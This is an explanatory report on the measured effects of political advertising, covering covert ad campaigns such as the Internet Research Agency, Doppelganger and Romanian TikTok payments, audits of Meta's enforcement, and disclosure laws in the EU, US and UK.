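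Language models also have trouble simulating how a single person changes their mind. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. The researchers then had six language models predict the new answers from each person's original answers, demographics and personality.

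Five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction, but their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by less, and they failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Without the original answers, all six failed, and demographic and personality details didn't reliably help.

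These errors matter for advertising because a campaign's gain may come from a few people changing sides while everyone else's opinion stays the same. A simulation in which many people shift slightly can match the average opinion but get the votes wrong. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which each round's errors carry over into the next. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also uses simulated participants, presents its findings as hypotheses to test on people, not as direct evidence of how human groups respond.

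### How to calibrate a model to ad data

*Evaluating Policy Effects through Opinion Dynamics and Network Sampling* (2025) lists two ways to estimate how strongly people influence each other: running controlled experiments that track how people adjust their beliefs, and fitting a model to observational data. Observational data can give misleading estimates of the effect of ads, because campaigns show most ads to their own supporters, and friends often agree for reasons other than influence.

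A better design would randomize twice. Researchers would first choose which communities get the ads, and then withhold them from a few randomly chosen users in those communities. The gap between communities gives the total effect, *T*, and the gap between users in the same community gives the part that an ordinary experiment would find. Dividing the second gap by the first gives *w*, the weight of the innate opinion, and the advertiser's weight follows:

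β = *w* × *T* ÷ (*z* − *s* − *T*)

For example, suppose the ads shift whole communities by 1 point, and users without ads differ from their neighbours by 0.2 points. Then *w* is 0.2. With an innate opinion of 0.5 and an advertiser at 1, β is 0.2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.004. Measuring how fast the effect fades after the ads stop would show how much real time one round represents.

The model would also need data on who posts and who only reads. Theologis, Gionis and colleagues (2026), in *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media*, criticise the Friedkin-Johnsen model for assuming that everyone posts and reads in every round. They simulated two groups of 50 people with opposite innate opinions. When one group posted a lot and read little, the average opinion was about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same group read a lot and posted little, it was about 0.48. Innate opinions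 were the same in both cases, so a campaign that ignored posting habits could mistake this difference for an effect of its ads.

According to *Linking theory and empirics* (2021), calibration is extremely difficult, and data collected for one model may be useless for another. A good fit alone also proves little, since *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) notes that earlier researchers had checked their models on the same data they used to calibrate them. A fair test would estimate the weights in some communities and use them to predict the effect of the ads in others.

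Such a test would need about 1,200 areas to detect a one-point shift four times out of five. The Florida experiment covered 210 ZIP codes and had a standard error of 0.85 points. Reducing that error to the required 0.36 points or so would take nearly six times as many areas.

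## Who has bought political reach covertly, and what did it achieve?

Some buyers of political ads hide who they are or what the ads are for. Investigators can often show that such a buyer spent money, because payments leave records. They can sometimes show how many people the ads reached, though platforms' reach figures are easy to misread. No one has shown that the ads changed opinion in any of the cases below, though they may have.

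### The Internet Research Agency

The best-known covert buyer is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, the agency worked at the direction of the Russian government to harm Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. It spent about $100,000 on 3,393 Facebook and Instagram ads over two years, almost all of it in roubles. Fortune (2017) put all digital political advertising in the 2016 campaign at more than $1 billion, about 10,000 times what the agency spent. The agency's share would still be tiny if the true total were several times smaller.

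Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of the ads, at a cost of less than a cent per person. *Hard Questions* (Schrage, 2017), a Facebook statement on the ads, reported that 56 percent of the impressions came after the election, too late to affect votes. Half of the ads cost less than $3, and Facebook never showed about a quarter of them to anyone. Of the 1,519 ads that people saw before the election, only 77 mentioned Clinton or Trump. Most were about divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns.

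Some of the ads invited users to follow the agency's pages, which could then reach them for free. About 3.3 million users followed those pages, and Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people came across the agency's unpaid content. The operation cost around $1.25 million a month, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that ads were not key to it. An ad that gained a follower could still have had a lasting effect through later posts, but the published figures don't show how many followers came from ads.

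The best estimate from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues is 14 net votes per $1,000. At that rate, the agency's ads would have gained about 1,400 net votes, or only about 600 if the share of spending before the election matched the share of impressions. No survey could detect an effect this small. The rate comes from ordinary campaign ads, so it gives only a sense of scale.

The most direct test of the agency's influence on votes concerns its unpaid posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of users received 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the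 posts mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

People with more exposure did not move towards Trump. The estimated change in his vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter. Even an effect at the top of that interval, with each switch counted as two net votes, would have moved the national margin by only about a third of a point. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was larger, at 0.77 points, and Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

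This is fairly good evidence against a large direct effect, but exposure was not random, and the researchers couldn't see which posts people read. The comparison also leaves out most spillover.

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found evidence that Russian trolling did have an effect. On Russian public holidays, tweets from Russian troll accounts fell by 35 percent and the Democrats' chances in election betting markets peaked, as one would expect if the trolls were hurting Clinton on other days. However, the study includes seven such holidays a year and its 2016 betting data start in November 2014, so the result depends on only about 14 days. Betting odds also measure what traders expect, not how people vote. And a group of hackers whom security researchers linked to the Russian government seemed to stop work on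 holidays too, so the drop in trolling may not explain the change in odds.

### Doppelganger's ads on Meta

Doppelganger, a Russian operation, has used fake copies of real news websites and ads on Meta's platforms to try to weaken Western support for Ukraine. In 2024, an anonymous source leaked thousands of files from its operator, a Russian company called the Social Design Agency. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, compared the files with Meta's ad library. They estimate that Meta received about $455,000 for Doppelganger ads between 2022 and 2024, most of it after the EU imposed sanctions on the agency in July 2023.

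Only part of that sum comes from records. Meta reported $105,000 for 2022. The largest part, about $331,000, is an estimate that multiplies the reach of later ads by the price the agency had paid in 2022. The click figures are even less reliable, because the report gives 123,000 in its summary and 192,000 in its main text.

The agency's own screenshots give firmer numbers for May to July 2022, when it paid at least $48,000 for 15.2 million impressions and 74,000 clicks. That is about $3.20 per thousand impressions and 65 cents per click. Roughly one impression in 200 led to a visit to a propaganda site.

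*No Embargo In Sight*, by Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, gives a larger figure for Doppelganger's reach. It found 3,826 pro-Russian ads with a combined reach of more than 38 million accounts in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024, but that total counts someone who saw ten ads ten times. The daily average is more informative, at about 139,000 accounts in France, or 0.2 percent of the population, and 37,000 in Germany. Activity continued up to the European elections of June 2024. CheckFirst's *Unchecked Political Ads* lists at least 275 pro-Russian ads from May, which reached about 3.1 million accounts in four countries.

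In the leaked files, the Social Design Agency tried to measure its own success. Its staff took Meta's figures on misinformation, went through the posts of one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, and calculated what share of those posts dealt with the agency's content. They concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain. This method measures how much attention fact-checkers paid to Doppelganger, not what readers thought, and the agency had an obvious interest in reporting success. Meta, which had the opposite interest, said the operation had a low impact on its platform.

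### How many undeclared political ads does Meta miss?

Doppelganger's ads carried none of the labels that Meta required for political advertising. Meta relies on advertisers to declare political ads and uses software and human reviewers to look for undeclared ones. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) checked how well this worked between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers that had run at least one political ad. The table covers ads that had started running without the advertiser declaring them as political.

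| Facebook's decision | Actually political | Number of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as political | Yes | 32,487 |
| Flagged as political | No | 40,191 |
| Not flagged | Yes | 116,963 |

Facebook caught about 22 percent of the undeclared political ads, and more than half of the ads it flagged weren't political. The split between right and wrong flags is estimated from flagged US ads, 55 percent of which weren't political. Facebook missed 0.85 percent of the ads from clearly political advertisers in the United States, but up to 45 percent in other countries.

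These errors affect a small part of the market, because advertisers declared most of the 4.2 million political ads themselves. But the audit probably understates covert buying, because the researchers counted missed ads only from clearly political pages. A front organization that posed as a lifestyle page and never declared a political ad would not appear in the data. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* also notes that the ads Facebook missed disappeared from its public archive once they stopped running.

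In the 2024 audit *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud and colleagues used a language model to classify 30 million ads from January and February of that year in 16 EU countries. They estimate that advertisers failed to declare 66 percent of political ads and that Meta caught less than 5 percent of those. Meta caught 22.8 percent in Ireland and 3.9 percent in Hungary, which suggests that enforcement was weaker in less widely spoken languages. About 60 percent of the ads that Meta flagged weren't political.

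The two audits define and count political ads differently, so comparing them doesn't prove that enforcement got worse. The later figures may also overstate how many political ads Meta missed. Most of the 30 million ads were commercial, and if the language model wrongly classified even 1 percent of those as political, that would add about 300,000 ads to the total. A simpler check that avoids most of this problem found that Meta flagged only 16.3 percent of 293 undeclared political ads in France that named President Emmanuel Macron.

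### A proxy group in Hungary

Hungary provides a recent example of undeclared ads from a domestic buyer. Before the April 2026 parliamentary election, the National Resistance Movement promoted nine AI-generated videos, many of which attacked the opposition leader Péter Magyar. Krekó and Molnár, in *The Houdini Ads*, describe the group as a proxy for the governing party, Fidesz. The group ran 94 ads between October 2025 and mid-February 2026, after Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the EU. Meta eventually labelled 89 of them as political, but by then the group had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000).

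The four most popular videos got 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views in a country of fewer than 10 million people. Comparable videos that the group did not promote got between 14,000 and 57,000, so the money clearly bought reach. The group may have promoted the videos it expected to do best, but that could hardly explain a gap of several hundred times. Each video reached fewer people than its view count suggests, because many Hungarians must have seen the same video repeatedly.

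Krekó and Molnár present no evidence that the videos changed opinions. Fidesz was trailing by more than 10 points in the polls at the time, but this doesn't show that the ads failed.

### Payments for TikTok promotion in Romania

In Romania, the disputed money went to TikTok users. Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian candidate who had polled extremely low, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. DW reported that the court said it wanted to ensure the process was correct and legal, so the decision does not establish that TikTok changed people's votes.

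Most of what is known about the payments comes from intelligence records and prosecutors. According to declassified records described by RFE/RL, some 25,000 TikTok accounts promoted Georgescu. Between 24 October and 24 November, the businessman Bogdan Peșchir allegedly paid $381,000 to users of some of the accounts involved. Georgescu says he spent nothing on his campaign.

In March 2025, prosecutors accused Peșchir of 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to VSquare. The number of counts had risen to 874 when they sent him to trial on 9 October 2026, according to *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026). *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026), an article based on the prosecutors' request for his arrest, mentions a million euros for promotion on TikTok. Peșchir's defence, according to *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de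 „Regele TikTok-ului”* (Buciu, 2026), is that he placed no conditions on the political choices of the people he gave money to. The charge matters to the question of what the money bought, because bribing people for their own votes is different from paying them to reach others.

It is also unclear who else paid. The intelligence records pointed to a "state actor", which many people took to mean Russia. Cenusa (2024), in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, reported evidence from the tax authority that the governing National Liberal Party had funded a TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. This evidence doesn't rule out other backers, so Cenusa goes too far in concluding that it clears Russia. In another version, given in the headline of Buciu's article, a campaign for the Liberals' own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, ended up supporting Georgescu instead.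 VSquare reports that journalists also found conventional advertising, in which a network of 18 websites published pro-Georgescu articles and promoted them with Facebook ads.

A large effect seems most plausible in this case because Georgescu rose so suddenly. But he received about 2.1 million votes, and even at 30 net votes per $1,000, the upper limit for Facebook and Instagram ads in the US, $879,000 would have gained him only about 26,000. The payments could have gained more than that, since reach costs less in Romania and a trusted creator may persuade people better than an ad. Still, most of his support probably had other causes, such as discontent with the established parties. The payments may also have started a trend that TikTok's algorithm then spread for free. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed, because there is no comparable group of voters who missed the campaign.

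### Hidden money behind American influencers

Russian operatives allegedly channelled $10 million to Tenet Media, about 100 times what the Internet Research Agency spent on ads. According to the 2024 indictment, the company had posted nearly 2,000 videos, with more than 16 million views on YouTube. If the allegation is true, the operatives paid about $600 per thousand views, while presidential campaigns in 2020 paid about $25 per thousand impressions on Facebook and Instagram. This was an expensive way to buy reach, even though watching a video takes more attention than scrolling past an ad and the creators also posted on other platforms. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators who appeared in the videos, and several said they hadn't known where the money came from.

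No one knows whether the videos changed any opinions. Tenet's viewers had mostly chosen commentators they already liked, so their opinions may not have shifted like those of the new followers Chmel and colleagues studied.

Undisclosed payments from domestic campaigns rarely come to light. Evidence of hidden funding usually comes from a leak or a prosecution, and these payments are often legal, so prosecutors often have nothing to investigate.

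### Why nobody has shown a change in opinion

Covert buyers have no reason to set aside a control group for researchers, and researchers cannot ethically expose voters to foreign propaganda during an election. Researchers also usually discover the ads months later, when it is too late to ask viewers what they thought before seeing them. Eady and colleagues could make their comparison only because they had started surveying Twitter users for other purposes before anyone knew which accounts were Russian.

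Small budgets make effects even harder to detect. Even the experiment by Allcott and colleagues was too small to detect a clear effect of all political ads on Facebook, so a study of one buyer who spent a few hundred thousand dollars is unlikely to find one. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because they exclude buyers who were never discovered.

### Can covert ads do harm without persuading anyone?

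Covert advertising can be harmful even if it changes no votes, because it deceives voters. They can't properly judge a foreign government's message if they believe it comes from a fellow citizen. The Internet Research Agency also drew real people into its work, paying one African-American activist about $700 to teach self-defence classes in a park.

Fraudulent political ads are the clearest cases of harm without persuasion, because their victims lose money or privacy whatever they think of the politicians shown. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identifies 63 scam advertisers that spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, almost 500 times what the Internet Research Agency spent. Some used deepfakes of politicians to promote government benefits that didn't exist. ProPublica investigated a network that had run roughly 100,000 misleading ads about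 elections and social issues. People who clicked on some of these ads were asked for personal information, which the network sold to telemarketers.

A loss of trust is harder to establish. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which led some of them to doubt the election result. This is a plausible claim about changed opinions, but their study didn't test it. If they are right, much of the damage came from publicity about the operation, and exaggerated reports of its power would have added to it. The Social Design Agency counted fact-checks as successes, which suggests that its staff also valued the publicity. Researchers still have to expose such campaigns if anyone is to stop them, but they can avoid exaggerating the campaigns' power, for instance by not presenting 38 million repeated contacts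 as 38 million people.

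## What must advertisers and platforms disclose?

Covert campaigns depend on voters not knowing who paid for what they see, so disclosure laws make advertisers and platforms publish facts about each political ad. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), or TTPA, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The United States leaves much of disclosure law to its states, and the United Kingdom requires disclosure of little more than a name and an address.

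### What counts as a political ad in the EU

Under the TTPA, any ad by or for a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, is political unless it is purely private or commercial. An ad from anyone else is political if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or the making of a law or regulation. The link between the message and its potential influence must be clear and substantial. To judge this, the advertiser and the platform must consider all the ad's features, including its content, sponsor, language, timing, method of distribution, audience and objective.

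The transparency rules don't cover ordinary unpaid posts, or personal opinions and journalism that no third party pays for. But if a party pays a creator to publish a political message, the rules apply even though the platform receives no money.

The advertiser has to declare whether an ad is political and is responsible for the answer. The platform has to demand a correction only if the declaration is "manifestly erroneous", meaning obviously wrong without any research. A dishonest advertiser can therefore avoid correction if the false declaration isn't obvious. In the 2024 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, advertisers failed to declare most political ads.

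### A charity's climate ad

Suppose an environmental charity with no ties to a party pays €2,000 to promote a short video. Because the charity isn't a political actor, the disclosure rules apply only if the video is liable and designed to influence a vote or a law. The table applies that test to four versions of the video.

| Version | Political? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Help us plant 10,000 trees" | Almost certainly not | No link to a vote or a law |
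| "Europe must cut emissions faster" | Unclear | Concerns policy, but no particular decision |
| The same words, shown in marginal districts three weeks before an election | Probably | The timing and audience suggest an attempt to influence votes |
| "Ask your MP to vote for the clean air bill" | Yes | Tries to influence a specific law |

The second version is hard to classify because almost any message about climate policy could eventually affect a law. The word "liable" doesn't help much. Allcott and colleagues' best estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000, so the charity's €2,000 would gain about 30 votes. Hardly any single ad could decide an election, so "liable" presumably refers to a possible contribution rather than a likely effect on the result.

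"Designed" is more useful, because the regulation requires the intention to be evident from the ad's features at the time. If the video went viral before a vote in parliament, that alone wouldn't make it political. But the regulation doesn't set how much weight each feature carries. The European Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) were meant to help with such cases. EASA (2026), a European alliance of advertising self-regulators, objected that draft guidance did not treat the listed features neutrally enough.

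A charity advertising in the EU has to decide whether its ad is political before buying it. It risks a fine if it wrongly leaves the ad undeclared, but if it declares the ad, it can't run it on Facebook or YouTube, because Meta and Google have stopped selling political ads in the EU. A cautious charity might therefore drop the message, while a less cautious one has a reason to call the ad non-political.

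### What the label and the notice contain

A political ad must carry a prominent label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must also name any election or law the ad concerns and state whether the advertiser or platform used personal data to choose the audience. The label must stay attached when people share the ad.

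The label leads to a longer transparency notice, which includes:

- the amount paid for the ad and, where relevant, for the whole campaign
- whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from outside the EU
- the number of views and reactions, where it is technically feasible to count them
- for ads aimed with personal data, the groups targeted, the kinds of data used, the number of people who received the ad, and any use of AI to choose them

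Readers can use these figures to calculate the ad's price per view and how often people saw it. If the charity's notice listed 400,000 views by 100,000 people for €2,000, the ad would have cost €5 per thousand views, and each person would have seen it four times on average.

Explaining why those 100,000 people saw the ad is harder. Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, argues that platforms built their ad systems to make fast predictions, and that the systems lack the records needed to explain each decision to a regulator. A notice could list the charity's targeting settings accurately and still reveal little about how the platform chose viewers within that audience.

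### Consent and personal data

The TTPA doesn't only require disclosure. It also limits the use of personal data, both by advertisers who target an ad and by platforms that optimise its delivery. Three conditions apply:

1. Whoever controls the data must have collected it directly from the person concerned.
2. That person must have explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
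3. Nobody may use sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, to build a profile of the person.

Nobody may target political ads at people known to be at least a year below voting age. Parties and charities can still send newsletters to their own members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they don't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

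These limits would rule out much of what American campaigns did in 2020, when most political impressions on Facebook came from list-targeted ads. A party could no longer upload a list of voters bought from a data broker, and could use its own list only if the people on it had agreed. "Lookalike" audiences based on a party's supporters would probably be illegal even with consent, because the regulation's introduction treats political views inferred from other data as sensitive. For the same reason, a party might not be able to target people who had visited its website.

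The rules also affect the ad auction. A platform needs consent to use personal data to predict who will click on a political ad, even if the advertiser asked for no targeting.

It isn't entirely clear what service platforms must offer users who refuse the data processing. Article 18 entitles them to an equivalent service without political advertising. The introduction, which helps to interpret the articles but doesn't override them, describes a service without the data processing, which could still carry untargeted political ads. If the wording of Article 18 applies, a campaign can't reach those users through paid ads at all.

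### Foreign sponsors, records and fines

In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors of ads connected with it must be EU citizens, permanent residents with a right to vote in it, or organisations that are based in the EU and not ultimately controlled from outside. Countries may set stricter rules. Sponsors only have to declare that they qualify, so the ban on foreign sponsors makes it easier to punish one who lies, but it won't stop one who hides behind a local company unless somebody investigates. Outside those three months, the TTPA lets foreign sponsors buy ads, but the origin of the money must be disclosed.

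Companies that provide political advertising services must keep records of each ad and its cost, funding and sponsor for seven years. Journalists, approved researchers, election observers, civil society groups and political actors can request the information. The company has up to a month to reply and may give amounts as ranges.

Fines can reach 6 percent of a sponsor's or company's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. The maximum would be €120,000 for a charity with an income of €2 million, and close to $10 billion for Meta, whose revenue was about $165 billion in 2024. Data protection authorities enforce the consent rules separately and can impose fines under general EU privacy law.

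Enforcement may still come too late for an election. The country where a platform has its main EU base supervises it, so Ireland supervises Meta. If the Hungarian authorities suspected a breach by Meta, they would have to notify the Irish authorities, who could take a month to report what they had done. Platforms, by contrast, must process complaints within 48 hours in the last month before a vote.

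### The archive of all ads

The EU's Digital Services Act, its general law on online platforms, is the legal basis for most European ad libraries. Article 39 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable archive of every ad they show. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser and payer, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. It must stay in the archive for a year after the ad last appeared.

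The ad archive required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't have to include prices. For political ads, the EU's political advertising regulation (TTPA) requires disclosure of the amounts spent and extends the retention period to seven years. But the DSA archive covers all ads, so it should also contain undeclared political ads, which makes it better for finding covert buyers.

The Commission has started to enforce this duty. It fined X in December 2025, partly because X's ad archive was opaque and unreliable, and also for its misleading blue checkmark and restrictions on researchers (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X then promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and automated access. A board of national regulators considered X's overall plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it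 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out.

TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments. It agreed to show each ad as it appears in the feed, including its links, and to update its ad archive within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*. It will also publish advertisers' targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached. The commitments last for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

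ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox must also comply with these rules by the end of December 2026, Rijo reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In November, the Commission asked for evidence to help it write technical guidelines for the archives, according to *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December concerned the risks of scam ads, not Meta's archive.

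So far the results are limited. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not made it clearer whether platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. The TTPA also provides for a single European archive of political ads, but it isn't finished. The Commission launched a pilot version on 12 October 2026, a year after the regulation took full effect, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

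### Federal rules in the United States

Since March 2023, Federal Election Commission rules have explicitly required a disclaimer on political ads placed for a fee on another person's website, app or ad platform. The disclaimer must state who paid and, in many cases, whether a candidate authorised the ad. If the full text would fill more than a quarter of the ad, a shorter version with a link is enough.

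The rule covers all such ads by registered political committees. Ads by anyone else need a disclaimer only if they explicitly call for a candidate's election or defeat, or ask for campaign donations. None of the charity's four videos would need one. Most of the Internet Research Agency's ads in 2016 didn't mention a candidate, so the rule would have revealed little about them even if the agency had complied honestly.

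Television rules go further. A group that spends more than $10,000 on broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election has to report the spending, even if the ads don't tell people how to vote. Equivalent ads in social media feeds are exempt. The Honest Ads Act, first introduced in 2017, would extend the rule to them. It would also require large platforms to keep a public file on political buyers who spend more than $500 a year, covering ads about national issues as well as candidates. The file would include each ad's price, targeted audience and number of views. Congress has never passed the bill, so no federal law requires Meta to run its ad library.

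Disclosure rules also have gaps for paid influencers. The Federal Trade Commission's rules on paid endorsements cover products and services, not candidates. US campaigns report payments to an agency but don't have to name the creators it hires. The EU's rules cover influencers' paid political posts, but a platform may not know that a party has paid a creator unless the party or the creator declares it. *Undue Influence(rs)* (2025), a paper from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, argues that platforms must therefore do more under the Digital Services Act to reduce the risk that these posts deceive voters.

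### Washington State against Meta

Some states fill part of the federal gap. In Washington State, platforms must publish details of political ads or send them within two business days to anyone who asks. These details include the exact cost, the audience targeted and reached, and the number of impressions. Meta's Ad Library did not provide all of them, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

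Three people made 12 requests to Meta, and Meta did not dispute that its answers broke the law. The trial court counted each ad in each request as a separate violation, imposed the maximum penalty and tripled it because the violations were intentional:

822 violations × $10,000 × 3 = $24.66 million

Legal costs brought the total to about $35.2 million. The penalty is believed to be the largest ever for campaign finance violations in the US, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026).

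In June 2026, six of the court's nine justices agreed that Meta was liable, but they disagreed on the constitutional test. Three of the six applied "exacting scrutiny", under which a disclosure law must be substantially related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it. The other three applied a more lenient test. The remaining three justices wanted a trial on how much the law burdens Meta. Because of these divisions, the ruling is a weak guide to how other courts will decide.

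A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2019, when it blocked a similar Maryland law from applying to newspapers' websites, but it expressly left social media aside. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), filed on 13 November, Meta's lawyers asked the US Supreme Court to resolve what they see as a conflict between the two decisions. A Washington judge has suspended the order for full compliance, as Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* reports.

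### Digital imprints in the United Kingdom

The Elections Act 2022 has required an imprint on digital political material in the UK since November 2023. The imprint gives the name and address of the person who caused the material to be published and of anyone on whose behalf they acted. All paid ads that aim to influence support for a party, candidate, elected politician or referendum outcome must have one, whoever buys them and at any time of year. Parties, candidates, elected politicians and registered campaigners also need an imprint on much of their unpaid content, which the EU and US rules on paid ads do not cover.

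The charity's general climate ad would not normally need an imprint, because it supports no party or politician. The Act also doesn't require a public archive, or disclosure of an ad's price or targeting. It helps voters find out who is behind an ad, but doesn't help researchers find out how many people saw it.

### Ads made with AI

The TTPA requires disclosure when AI helps to choose an ad's audience, but not when AI makes the ad. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people, places or events are artificial. Washington's archive rules cover AI-made media only if the platform supplied the tool, so a campaign that used outside software would have nothing to report under that provision.

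More than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made election material. Most require a label, while a few ban such material shortly before an election. Courts may overturn some of these laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down, on free speech grounds, a California law that banned deceptive election deepfakes and required labels on satirical ones.

### From budget to opinion

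The next table compares what each law makes public about an individual ad that it covers.

| | TTPA | DSA archive | Washington State | US federal disclaimer | UK imprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid or is responsible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Audience targeted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Number of people or views | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
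| Change in opinion | No | No | No | No | No |

Disclosures under the TTPA and Washington's law give the most information about how much exposure ad spending buys, but they don't show how many ads each person saw. None of the laws' disclosures show whether an ad changed opinions, because measuring that takes an experiment.

### Objections to these laws

Meta argues that Washington's law reduces political speech. A candidate who wants to win will put up with disclosure, but a platform that earns little from political ads in one state can stop selling them, as Meta and Google did in Washington. Several industry groups told the court that the law "promotes only silence", according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Meta In Battle Over Political Ads*.

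The Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion responds that the law exists to inform voters, not to maximise the number of ads, and that Meta chose to stop selling them. The Campaign Legal Center's *Meta Violated Washington State Disclosure Requirements, State Court Rules* stresses that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban would. This is a good answer to the charge that the state silenced anyone, but it is less help to a candidate who can't afford television and has lost access to cheap online ads. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) points out that targeted ads can particularly help small and new parties, because a party can pay to reach only the voters it is likely to win.

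Meta also says that complying would be burdensome. An expert for the state estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000. Meta's expert replied that finding every political ad would require ongoing human review, but gave no total cost. Meta conceded in court that it could comply. The burden argument is therefore weak for Meta, though it would be stronger for a small platform that had to follow different rules in dozens of states.

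Only the platform knows who actually saw an ad, so its disclosures are not redundant, even though campaigns already report much of the information. Critics also object that only three people ever asked Meta for it, but a journalist who makes one request can inform thousands of readers.

Consent rules protect the privacy of the people campaigns target, but privacy is also an argument against making sponsors disclose personal details. Washington's rules can require publication of a sponsor's home address, which someone who funds an ad on an unpopular cause may have good reason to keep private. Under the TTPA, an individual sponsor's notice must include a name and email address, but a postal address only if it is already public.

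The TTPA also gives small companies concessions such as longer deadlines, fewer reports and free hosting in the European archive. These mostly help businesses that sell or publish ads, but a small charity that buys an ad still has to classify it correctly and supply the details.

### Do labels change how people respond?

Experts for Washington State testified that people may judge an ad differently if they know who paid for it and why they were targeted. This is plausible, but experiments on labels give it little support so far. A warning about personality targeting made little difference when Carrella and colleagues tested it, and an "AI-generated" label also made little difference in the experiment Hedrih described.

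Most disclosure laws require a label that names the sponsor, but neither experiment tested one. A voter might well discount a climate ad after learning that an oil company paid for it, but the name of an unfamiliar front group would mean nothing to most people. Both experiments also put the label where participants were likely to read it, so its effect in a feed is probably smaller.

Ad archives can be useful even if viewers ignore the labels. Bouchaud and colleagues used Meta's archive to trace Doppelganger's ads, which carried no political label. Such publicity can expose a buyer or lead to sanctions, but it usually comes after people have seen the ads.

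## What happens when platforms stop selling political ads?

Several companies have responded to the EU's new rules by ending political ad sales, which leaves them far less to disclose. Twitter (now X) made the first large withdrawal well before those rules, announcing in October 2019 that it would stop selling political ads worldwide. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that politicians should earn their reach instead of buying it. After Elon Musk bought the company, it loosened the ban in January 2023 and reopened to US candidates and parties that August. TikTok has refused political ads everywhere since 2019, according to *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026).

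Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop serving political ads in the EU before the TTPA took full effect. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, the company complained that the law's definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably to so many ads. It also said it lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries, and that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

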